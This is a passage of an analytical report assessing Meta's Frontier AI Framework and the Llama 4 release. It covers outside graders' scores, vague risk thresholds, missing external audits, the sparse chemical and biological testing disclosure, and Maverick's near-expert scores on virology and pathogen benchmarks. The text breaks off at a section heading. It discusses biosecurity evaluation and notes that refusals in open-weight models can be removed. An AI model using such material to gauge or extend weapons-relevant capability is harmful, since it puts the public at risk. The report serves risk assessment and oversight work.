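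The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of experts to give AI companies letter grades. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, gave Meta a D+ for its framework and a D overall. Google DeepMind and xAI also received a D+ for their frameworks, while Anthropic and OpenAI received a C. On the panel's scale, a D meant that the framework would prevent catastrophic risks "with a low degree of confidence", and a C meant moderate confidence.

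This grade was not independent of SaferAI's work, because the institute gave the panel SaferAI's scores of 24 June 2025 and the quotations behind them. Each member decided how much weight to give each part. SaferAI had scored Meta at 26%, Google DeepMind at 22% and xAI at 19%, yet the panel gave all three companies the same grade. One reviewer said they put more weight on treatment and governance because understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. Those were Meta's two weakest dimensions, so this weighting would have removed much of its lead.

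Later editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are less informative about the 2025 text. The winter edition (2025), published that December, covered eight companies. Meta came sixth, according to Fortune (2025), and again received a D overall. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) raised Meta to a D+ overall, fourth of nine companies, and gave its framework a C-. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the C- probably reflects Meta's 2026 rewrite rather than a more favourable view of the original.

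METR compared the companies' frameworks without grading them. The December 2025 edition of its comparison lists which of nine common elements each framework included, such as thresholds, conditions for halting development and a plan for how often to test. Meta was one of six companies whose frameworks had all nine. SaferAI gave those six companies scores between 18% and 34%.

The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether an element was present, while SaferAI assessed how fully the company had specified it. For example, METR listed Meta as addressing the timing of tests. In June, SaferAI had given Meta 10% for linking tests to increases in the computing power used for training and 0% for setting fixed intervals between tests. Meta had written that it would test periodically, but not how often.

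### Too vague

All the reviewers who judged Meta's thresholds found them imprecise, but most had the same complaint about other companies, and SaferAI rated Meta above most of its competitors on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how well they described in words the harm they would not accept. Meta got the highest score, 75%, because it listed the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area it covered. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Meta scored 50%, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, for describing in words the thresholds that signal rising risk. All three used tiers that trigger different responses, such as Meta's High and Critical.

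Meta's score for analysis and evaluation was still only 27%, largely because it attached so few numbers to those descriptions. In June SaferAI had given it 0% for setting numerical thresholds for most risks, a criterion that the one figure in Meta's cyber scenarios would not have met. In December Meta scored 10% on the criterion for a numerical statement of acceptable risk, and only because it had said it hoped others would help improve the measurement of risks and benefits.

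Meta argued that the science of evaluation cannot yet support fixed metrics. That explains why it set no pass mark for an uplift study, but it is a weaker excuse for not specifying how much harm counts as catastrophic, which a company can do without any test. OpenAI set its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI set its threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in losses. In its list of outcomes, Meta described biological weapons only as "medium-impact" or "high-impact".

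Meta also scored poorly on safeguards. It got 10% for defining how well they must work before deployment, because it referred to reducing risk to moderate levels "without defining what counts as moderate", as the reviewers put it. This is slightly unfair, because Meta did define Moderate as the absence of significant uplift. But it didn't define "significant", so the standard is still incomplete. As an example of a measurable standard, the reviewers suggested that attempts to trick the model into answering should succeed less than 1% of the time. That would suit a closed model, but for an open-weight one it is more useful to measure what the model can do without its refusals.

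Meta's security commitment was also loosely worded. The company promised to protect a Critical model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets it decide that a protection costs too much. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for setting out who would have access to a model at each risk level, but 10% for the security measures.

The extracts METR collected show that Meta's wording was typical. For biological weapons, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, OpenAI whether it offered "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Microsoft whether it gave "meaningful uplift". None of these phrases contains a number. Some companies defined the baseline more exactly, however. OpenAI measured assistance against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured added harm against a world without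 generative AI. Unlike Meta's baseline, these do not rise as new models appear.

The Future of Life Institute's panel concluded in July 2025 that none of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had specified concrete pause triggers that outsiders could verify. A year later, the institute was still recommending that Meta make its thresholds measurable.

### Too hard to reach

A company can define its thresholds precisely and still set them so high that no model would ever reach them. The Center for AI Policy suspected Meta of something similar, arguing that Meta's narrow definitions gave it grounds to apply safeguards to fewer models.

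Collman and two colleagues saw the problem earlier in the process, in Meta's rule that it must be able to identify a causal path to an outcome before including that outcome. They pointed out that failing to find a path does not show that none exists. They accepted that a failed search is some evidence of safety and could form part of a sound policy. But they objected that Meta left out every danger it could not explicitly anticipate, and so treated those dangers as if they posed no risk.

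Another of their arguments is about Google DeepMind but applies at least as well to Meta. DeepMind bases its thresholds on the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Collman and colleagues doubted that such a set exists, because quite different abilities might each be enough. For instance, a model might help create a dangerous pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology or through an exceptional ability to plan and delegate work. If so, a company that requires several abilities together could miss a model that is outstanding at one of them.

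In Meta's defence, a company cannot test for dangers it has not thought of, and Meta's criteria at least lead to tests that somebody can carry out. Collman and colleagues would answer that the company should estimate how much risk its tests miss, even if the estimate is a guess. They think a rough figure is far more useful than none, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They noted that NASA publishes estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure. However, NASA can base its estimates on tested components and a long record of flights, and nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled attacks. A guess would have some value because it would make a company's assumptions visible, but it would not give staff a reliable reason to approve or block a particular model.

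Reviewers were more favorable about what Meta would do once a model had crossed the top threshold. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50% for its commitment to stop development. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received the same score, and no company scored higher. The reviewers considered the commitment clear but marked it down because they thought the words "uniquely enable" measured risk "relative to existing capabilities rather than absolute harm".

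SaferAI's scores don't show whether the thresholds are too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company earns points under their criteria for having a process, even a poor one, and could score well with thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The other reviewers based their arguments on the framework's wording, and none of them ran a model through Meta's process.

The framework is also narrow in scope, so a model could pose serious risks for which Meta has set no threshold. METR listed only two areas of risk for Meta, compared with five for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's panel considered limited scope the main fault of all the frameworks it examined. Stelling and colleagues added that Meta had published criteria for including a risk but had not explained why the risks it left out did not meet them. The narrow scope matters less for biology, which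 Meta covered, than for the loss of human control over AI systems.

### No outside check

The Center for AI Policy concluded that the United States needed binding, independent safety evaluations because nothing obliged Meta to follow its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel also called the lack of external oversight a fundamental weakness of the frameworks, though it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with early efforts to involve outsiders.

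SaferAI's June scores, which the institute reproduced, show how this applied to Meta. The company did well on some internal procedures, scoring 75% for explaining how it would decide whether to go ahead with a model. It scored 50% for having outsiders validate its account of how disasters could happen, since it had promised to consult external experts on its threat scenarios. But it gave outsiders no formal part in judging whether a model had made an attack possible, and it scored 10% for external auditors. It scored 0% for an internal audit function and for a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

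Such an audit would address the worry about vagueness most directly, because an auditor who sees the confidential test results can assess a judgement that the public can't. Stelling and colleagues similarly wrote that auditors can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are weak. Meta's reason for withholding details of biological threats from the public doesn't apply to a vetted auditor bound by confidentiality.

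Since the first reviews, California has passed Senate Bill 53, which now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law came too late to cover the release of Llama 4, and clear thresholds are still needed. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator who accused a company of releasing a model with "significant" uplift would first have to show what the company meant by that word.

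Meta did not return the survey that the Future of Life Institute sent to companies in May 2025, which included questions about external testing. It did return the survey for the institute's 2026 edition, which credited Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats but still recommended that the company set up a way to audit its framework.

### How much the grades disagree

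SaferAI scored Meta's framework in June 2025 and again in December. Meta did not replace the framework until 2026, so any change in the scores came from how SaferAI graded it.

| SaferAI's scores for Meta | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 26% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 33% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 36% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 19% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 15% |
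| Describes in words the harm it will not accept | 90% | 75% |
| Describes its risk thresholds in words | 50% | 50% |
| Commits to halt if safeguards are inadequate | 90% | 50% |

The criteria changed slightly between June and December, although Stelling and colleagues describe their method as fixed over time. For example, a company had to describe unacceptable harm for "most" risks in June but for "all" of them in December. The graders also seem to have become stricter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each graded on the same version of their policy both times, yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for describing their thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%. Meta's stayed at 50%, which brought it level with them.

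The total score for an unchanged document can therefore move by five percentage points in six months, so Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in December means very little. The broader pattern is more reliable, since both times Meta scored well above its own average on analysis, scored poorly on governance, and finished well behind Anthropic and OpenAI overall.

Other trackers disagree because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project evaluating companies' general safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They attribute the difference from their own findings to AI Lab Watch's use of broader evidence, including safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks. There, Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling threats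 and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind more often reserved the right to decide later. SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful for judging what Meta promised, and AI Lab Watch's for judging how the company behaves.

Neither kind of score measures how dangerous a model is. Stelling and colleagues warned that the scores might underrate a company that is careful in private but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cited xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share test results. A weak framework makes the release of a dangerous model more likely, but even a careless process will do no harm if the model has little ability in biology.

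## What did Meta report about testing Llama 4, and was it enough?

Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological weapons risk, but it did not name the tests, publish any scores or state its conclusion. Outsiders could not tell from this account whether the model had reached a threshold. However, Meta had not promised much more, and in April 2025 the industry had no agreed standard for reporting such tests.

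### Two sentences in the model card

Meta described the tests in a section of the model card called "Critical Risks", which also covers child safety and cyberattacks. The heading for the tests mentions radiological, nuclear and explosive materials too, but the two sentences under it deal only with chemical and biological weapons. According to Microsoft's copy of the card, Meta used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether the model could "meaningfully increase" malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out attacks with these weapons. Meta also reported red teaming and testing for violations of its content policies in this area.

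The first sentence addresses the right question, which is whether the model increases what an attacker can do. This increase, or uplift, also separates High from Moderate in Meta's framework. But the framework refers to "significant" uplift, and Meta did not say whether a "meaningful" increase was the same standard. It also did not say which attackers it meant. A test of how much the model helps untrained people, the concern in CB 1, might reveal little about how much it helps the well-resourced specialists in CB 2 and CB 3.

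"Targeted evaluations" could mean multiple-choice questions, long answers marked by specialists, or a controlled uplift study. Without knowing which of these Meta ran, readers can't tell how much the testing could have shown.

The content-policy tests are less useful for an open-weight model. They measure how often the model gives answers that Meta forbids, which depends partly on refusal training that users can remove. Meta did not say whether it had removed the refusals before its other tests. Elsewhere in the card, it described testing Llama models for common uses together with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that filters questions and answers. If the weapons tests also used the filter, they would have understated what an attacker could get from the model alone. Meta had promised in its framework to test models with the tools an attacker might add, but the card does not confirm that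 it did.

Meta did not name the experts who designed the tests or say whether they worked for the company. It described its red team as experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning systems and "integrity", along with multilingual content specialists, but listed no biologists or chemists. However, Meta wrote that it consults specialists in each critical area early on and bases the red team's goals on those conversations, so biologists may have helped plan the attacks that others carried out. Meta may also have used a different team for this subject.

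Meta's account of its cybersecurity tests is fuller. The company said it held threat modelling exercises, identified the capabilities an attacker would need, and built challenges to test for them in Llama 4 and "peer models". It also concluded that the Llama 4 models do not introduce risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", at least in the version of the model card quoted in the *Meta Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. That sentence is missing from the copies hosted by Microsoft and NVIDIA, and it is unclear whether Meta added it later or the hosts left it out.

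None of the three versions contains a similar conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. The omission may just be careless drafting, but it left readers without even Meta's own opinion of the risk. In the same card, Meta published Llama 4's scores on more than a dozen tests of general ability, from mathematics to reading charts.

### What Meta had published about Llama 3

Meta had disclosed more about its testing a year earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its research paper on the previous generation, described an uplift study on chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two spent six hours writing plans for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had a moderate amount. A control group could use only the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3, equipped with web search and other tools. Specialists scored the plans. Meta found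 no significant uplift and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk.

This study was limited because writing a plan is very different from working in a laboratory, and because Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores. Readers therefore couldn't check whether the study was large enough to detect a moderate effect. But they did learn who took part, what the control group could use and what Meta concluded. The participants resembled the low- and moderate-skill actors that Meta later described in CB 1. The control group had no AI model, which made the comparison stricter than the one the 2025 framework allows, where existing models count as part of the baseline.

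In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta described its work on these weapons as uplift testing. In the Llama 4 card, it poses nearly the same question but uses the broader term "evaluations". Meta may have skipped the uplift study, as the framework allowed, or it may have chosen a looser word to cover several kinds of test.

Maverick did far better than the largest Llama 3.1 model on graduate-level science questions, so the earlier finding that the older model gave no significant help would be weak evidence about the newer one.

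### Did the framework cover Llama 4?

In the card, Meta did not mention the Frontier AI Framework or rate Llama 4 as Moderate, High or Critical. Stanford CRFM collected Meta's public statements on how it assesses risk and found no rating there either. CRFM cited the framework for Meta's thresholds and its general procedure for reviewing the risk that remains after mitigation, but Meta wrote both passages before releasing Llama 4, and neither is about that model.

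If the framework covered Llama 4, the release implies that Meta rated the models Moderate, because it had promised to release only models at that level. Meta may instead have considered the models outside the framework. The framework's wording allows this, because its introduction covers models that match the most advanced ones, while its glossary covers only those that exceed them.

Scout and Maverick probably did not meet the glossary's definition. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* reported Meta's claim that Maverick outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on several benchmarks. But GPT-4o was nearly a year old by then, and Flash was one of Google's lighter models. A version of Maverick came second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on LMArena, a site where people compare and vote on models' answers. Meta did not release that version, so the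 ranking is poor evidence about the model people could download. Even if it were good evidence, it would show at most that Maverick matched the leading model.

Whether the two models met the broader definition depends on which tests are used and how close a model must come to count as a match. The model card doesn't settle this, because Meta compared Llama 4's scores in it only with those of its own earlier models.

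Behemoth, the larger model still in training, was a stronger candidate for coverage by the framework. In a launch statement quoted by Stanford CRFM, Meta claimed that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. The framework does not specify whether a model must lead in every area or only some. If leading in some areas is enough, the framework covered Behemoth during training by Meta's own account. Meta had also trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs.

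The broader definition seems closer to what Meta intended. It uses the wording of the Seoul commitments, which the framework was meant to fulfil. Meta also wrote in the framework that it planned to keep releasing models openly "in line with the processes" it had set out, and Llama was its main family of open models. Meta later rated its code model Moderate, although that specialised model was hardly more advanced than the best general ones. Under the narrow definition, the policy would not have covered either of the models Meta released two months after publishing it.

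Even so, Meta broke no explicit promise in the framework by leaving out the rating, since it had planned only to keep sharing "relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models. The card is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Meta agreed to report publicly on how it was implementing them, except for sensitive information. Meta could have said that it had applied the framework, and this would not have revealed anything sensitive.

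### How trackers judged the disclosure

For its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had published about dangerous-capability tests on their leading models. It found that Meta reported tests for chemical and biological risks but gave "minimal details" and no quantitative results, and it wrote the same about Meta's cybersecurity tests.

| Developer and model | Detail on biological and chemical tests | Scores published? | Risk classification under its own framework? | Pages on the most serious risks |
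|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | High | Yes | Yes | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Yes | Yes | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal | No | No | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No tests reported | No | No | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No tests reported | No | No | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | No tests reported | No | No | None |

Among the four companies that reported any tests, Meta published the least, and it was the only one giving up control of the model it had tested. Its single page covered child safety and cyberattacks as well as weapons. Page counts are a crude measure, since Anthropic and OpenAI each covered two models in one document, and a long report can still describe poor tests. Meta did disclose more than three of the other companies did, including DeepSeek, whose R1 was also open-weight.

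Stanford CRFM assessed Meta for its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point or none for each kind of information it could disclose. Meta earned a point for listing the risks it had considered and another for publishing thresholds. It earned none for its risk test results, because the index required precise figures for most of the listed risks. The assessors noted that Meta described how it assessed risk but not what it found. They also thought it unclear whether that process covered the risks listed in the model card.

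Meta also scored zero on disclosing which outsiders had tested the model before release and which contractors had evaluated its risks. A company could earn those points even by saying it had used no outsiders. The zeros show only that Meta didn't disclose the information, and outsiders may still have tested Llama 4.

Stanford CRFM also looked for test results from before and after safety training, which would show how much the training reduced the risk. Meta published neither for Llama 4. This gap matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone can reverse the training. The results from before safety training would therefore have been at least as important as those from after it, which are closer to what users encounter when a model stays on a company's servers.

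### Measured against a reporting standard

These two assessments established that Meta had published little, but they did not detail what a good report on biological tests should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and some are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and by another model.

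The standard appeared in August 2025, four months after Llama 4, so Meta could not have followed it. It also applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and Meta didn't say whether it had used any. But the criteria are still a useful checklist for identifying what the card left out.

| Group of criteria | What a report should include | What Meta's card contains on chemical and biological tests |
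|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The attacker and ability each test concerns, the scores that would rule danger in or out, and a sample question | A general reference to malicious actors planning or carrying out attacks |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, how the marking scheme was written, and who or what marked the answers | A statement that experts designed some of the tests |
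| Preparation of the model | The exact version, which safeguards were active, and the methods used to get its best performance | The name "Llama 4", without specifying Scout or Maverick |
| Performance | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Nothing |
| Baseline | Human scores, or another comparison with an explanation | Nothing |
| Interpretation | A conclusion, what would disprove it, expected future performance, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | Nothing |

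Meta's passage probably satisfies none of the 28 criteria in full. It comes closest to meeting the first, which covers what each test measures and which threat it relates to. Even partial credit for that criterion requires a report to identify the type of attacker, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities of concern. Meta mentioned attackers only in general terms and named no capability.

The standard is demanding, and Meta's competitors did not meet it either. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. They set aside the sixth group of criteria when assessing individual tests. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's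 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. None of the three companies provided a sample question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or an explanation of what would lead it to abandon its conclusions.

Reed and colleagues excluded some other companies, which they did not name, because those companies had either published no report on their flagship model or published too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

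Reed and colleagues show how much a missing detail can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it was good enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and might have matched them on the rest. One of those comparisons is rough, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

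The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have hidden a real improvement.

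These examples also suggest that adding one percentage to the Llama 4 card would not have been enough, because readers would still have needed to know how experts scored and what form the questions took. Meta's statement that experts had designed some of the tests gives readers some idea of who wrote the questions, but not of how hard they were.

### Was Meta right to say so little?

Meta's best defence for withholding detailed test results is security. It had already left details of its threat scenarios out of the framework for that reason. A question-by-question account of the results could show an attacker which problems the model solves reliably and which need other help. Meta also cannot recall an open-weight model if someone later finds a dangerous use for something it published. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test less reliable.

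To reduce this risk, McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and changed or removed criteria that might require dangerous disclosures. They also allow a developer to redact most of a sample question. If a developer has to leave out sensitive details, it can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

Security is a good reason to withhold the questions and some of the detailed results, but it does not explain why Meta omitted its conclusion. Meta's rules allowed it to release Llama 4 only if the model gave no significant uplift. Publishing a finding of no significant uplift would not have told attackers how to do anything, and a low overall score might have discouraged them from trying. The security argument also fits poorly with Meta's decision to publish a conclusion about cyberattacks, where detailed results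 can be just as sensitive.

A second defence is Meta's general argument that outsiders can assess an open model for themselves. This is a real advantage over closed models, which outsiders can test only on the owner's terms, and researchers did later publish biology scores for Llama 4. But scores published after the release cannot show what Meta knew when it approved the models, or how its staff interpreted the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues considered good reporting especially important for open-weight models because releasing one is often irreversible.

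Judging Meta entirely by later reports is also unfair. OpenAI published its o3 report on 16 April, eleven days after Llama 4 came out. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 followed in May, and in late June Google DeepMind published the version of its Gemini report that Reed and colleagues examined. But Meta already had its own Llama 3 paper as a precedent. Researchers had also begun to examine such reports closely, and STREAM draws heavily on a checklist that one of its creators published in 2024.

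Meta could have given a better account without writing a long report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. In another short paragraph, Meta could have described the types of test, how the model compared with specialists, whether testers had removed its refusals, and which risk level the company had assigned. If Meta considered even that too sensitive, it could have asked an independent body to review the evidence and confirm the conclusion, but it mentioned no such review in the card.

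## How capable in biology did Llama 4 turn out to be?

Llama 4 Maverick scored about as well as human specialists, or somewhat better, on written tests of practical biology. It was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it scored zero on three of five tasks that required biological design software. Results like these warranted closer testing under Meta's framework, but they do not show that Maverick would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

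None of this was in the model card, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* still listed no method or scope for Meta's tests. The scores became public because Meta used Maverick as a comparison when it assessed later models. The first set appeared in the Code World Model report, originally published in September 2025, and the second in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026. Neither set includes the smaller Scout.

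### The tests and the scores

The three most informative tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time at most, so a score of 30% is well above chance. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), the experts who took the tests had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

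| Test | What it measures | Human experts | Maverick, 2025 report | Maverick, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in laboratory experiments with viruses | 22.0% | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 26.1% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of working with high-priority human pathogens | 31.0% | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 44.9% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Solving problems across a range of molecular biology tasks | 33.0% | 41.8% ± 6.7 | 41.2% |
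| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice knowledge of biology with harmful uses | See text | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 85.9% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | See text | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 77.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail | Not given | 15.9% ± 2.6 | Not given |
| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | Hands-on knowledge of work with safer stand-ins for dangerous agents | Not given | 71.8% ± 6.0 | Not given |
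| Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, several right answers | The same, with stricter marking | Not given | 40.7% ± 8.8 | Not given |
| Meta BioProtocol Proxy | Predicting, correcting and completing steps in protocols for low-risk organisms | Not given | 46.0% ± 4.8 | Not given |

Meta cites one expert score of about 60% on a subset of questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, and Maverick easily beat that score. But the test no longer separates models well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model about a year newer, beat Maverick by only four points on the biology questions, and Meta concluded that leading models had largely saturated the test.

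Meta developed its two proxy tests with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. The experts identified laboratory work that would matter to an attacker, then replaced the dangerous agents with less harmful ones that behave similarly. This makes the questions more relevant to the framework than those in a general biology exam. However, Meta published no human scores for either test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 71.8% is a typical score for a specialist or for a good student.

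### How firm is the lead over the experts?

The figures after the ± signs give 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the limited number of questions and the variation in Maverick's answers when Meta repeated the questions. For virology, the interval runs from about 20% to 35%, which includes the experts' 22%. For human pathogens, it runs from 30.8% to 48.0%, which only just includes the experts' 31%. Molecular biology is the only area where the whole interval lies above the expert score, with its lower end about two points higher.

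Maverick scored higher than the experts on all three tests, which is stronger evidence of a real advantage than any single result. But Meta listed the experts' scores with an error of zero, as if a different group of specialists would have got the same marks. Allowing for differences between experts would weaken even the molecular biology result, so it is safer to describe Maverick as "about expert level" than as "better than experts".

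Another small flaw in the virology comparison is that Meta used only the 101 questions without images, because its code model could not take visual tests, but seems to have taken the experts' score from the full test, which often combines text with images. Meta gives that score as 22.0%, close to the 22.1% that Ho and Berg (2025) report for the full test in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. The mismatch probably matters little, since Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the experts' score on the text-only questions at 21.1%.

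Meta's two sets of results differ by 1.2 points in virology, 5.5 on human pathogens and 0.6 in molecular biology, all well within the margins of the first set. Some of the difference may come from the settings. In the 2025 report Meta gave Maverick no system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a question, while in 2026 it normally used a fixed one for capability tests. Meta also removed refusals and technical errors before calculating the 2026 scores. It does not specify whether the 2026 virology test used the same 101 questions, although it used those 101 to measure refusals. The similar results suggest that the scores are repeatable, but they are not independent confirmation, because asking largely the same questions again cannot show whether those questions were representative.

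### Protocols and design software

Maverick looks less impressive on tests closer to planning an experiment. In BioLP-Bench, a model reads a laboratory protocol and explains, in its own words, which mistake would ruin the experiment, while ignoring harmless changes. Maverick did this correctly 15.9% of the time, against 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which draws on a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 companies, reports that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had by then beaten human experts on this test.

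Results on LAB-Bench, a collection of practical research tasks, support the same conclusion. In the 2025 report, Maverick and the other three models fell short of human experts on its questions about faulty protocols and DNA sequences. In 2026, Maverick scored 64.7% on the protocol questions and, with the help of software, 75.5% on the sequence questions. The 64.7% counts only the questions Maverick answered, which can overstate the ability of a model that skips the hard ones.

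Meta also tested whether models could use biological design software. It developed five tasks for this with the company Faculty and outside specialists. A score of 0 meant total failure, and 100 meant a result accurate enough for the biological task to succeed. Maverick scored 0 on both sequence analysis tasks and on one of the two tasks on how pathogens interact with their hosts. It scored 31.2 on the other host task and 57.1 on the protein design task, where it scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

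Maverick could have scored these zeros even if it had the biological knowledge. It had to run several programs in sequence and deliver its answer in a required format, and a model can fail at either while understanding the science. Better supporting software might have raised the scores. But an attacker using Maverick as released would have had the same difficulties, unless they could do that part of the work themselves.

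All these scores probably understate what the model could do. Meta did not train Maverick further on harmful biology to see how much better it could become. The company reasoned that a typical malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but that assumption is questionable because experts can download the model too. Meta also reported no search for the system prompt that worked best for Maverick, though it compared six on its code model. Safety training did not obviously lower the results, since Maverick refused none of the text questions in the 2025 report.

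### What outsiders found

Meta ran these tests itself and had reasons to want either result. A high score for Maverick made the newer code model look less unusual, but a low score would have made the release of Llama 4 look safer. Independent results would help show how capable Maverick was, but the outside evidence is less direct.

Concordia AI's summary gives no separate biology score for Llama 4, but it reports that open-weight models scored notably lower than closed ones on biological risk, while the two groups were roughly level in other areas. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that combines results from many general tests, ranked the model 15th of 101 at its release and 160th of 248 by mid-2026. Neither source measures what Maverick could do in a biology laboratory, but both are consistent with a capable model some way behind the leaders.

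*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, from the policy institute RAND, takes a more worrying view. RAND's researchers held long dialogues with three models from 2024, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards developing a biological weapon. If they are right, the same should be true of Maverick, which scored much higher than Llama 3.1 on graduate-level science. Meta's own study of Llama 3, however, had found no significant uplift when small teams wrote attack plans. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. RAND's researchers judged whether the models' guidance was accurate, while Meta measured whether people produced better plans with it. Accurate guidance is necessary for uplift, but people also have to understand it, notice when it goes wrong and carry it out.

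### What a written test can show

Ho and Berg examined this gap in June 2025, before Meta had published any scores for Maverick. They argued that a poor result on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a good result is highly ambiguous. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it is difficult and draws on practical knowledge that people rarely write down. They thought WMDP often resembled a science quiz. They also doubted the value of LAB-Bench's protocol questions, whose writers insert errors into published protocols, because an attacker could look up the correct version.

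None of these tests measures manual skill or access to a laboratory, both of which sceptics consider major obstacles to a biological weapon. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, and they did not regard the existing tests as strong evidence either way. They concluded that AI could plausibly help amateurs and that this was hard to rule out. On that reasoning, Maverick's virology score is too high to be reassuring and is a reason to investigate further.

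Zhang and colleagues gave such questions to novices instead of models. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds took the written tests, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In virology, the novices scored 5.1% without models. With models they scored 27.7%, more than the experts. Across all the tests, including programming tasks that 47 people with technical backgrounds attempted, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which made the odds of a correct answer about four times as high.

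Working alone, Maverick scored almost the same in virology as the assisted novices. A novice who simply copied its answers would probably have done far better than one with only a search engine, even allowing for possible differences in the questions. One large trial has tested whether such an advantage on written questions carries over to physical work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

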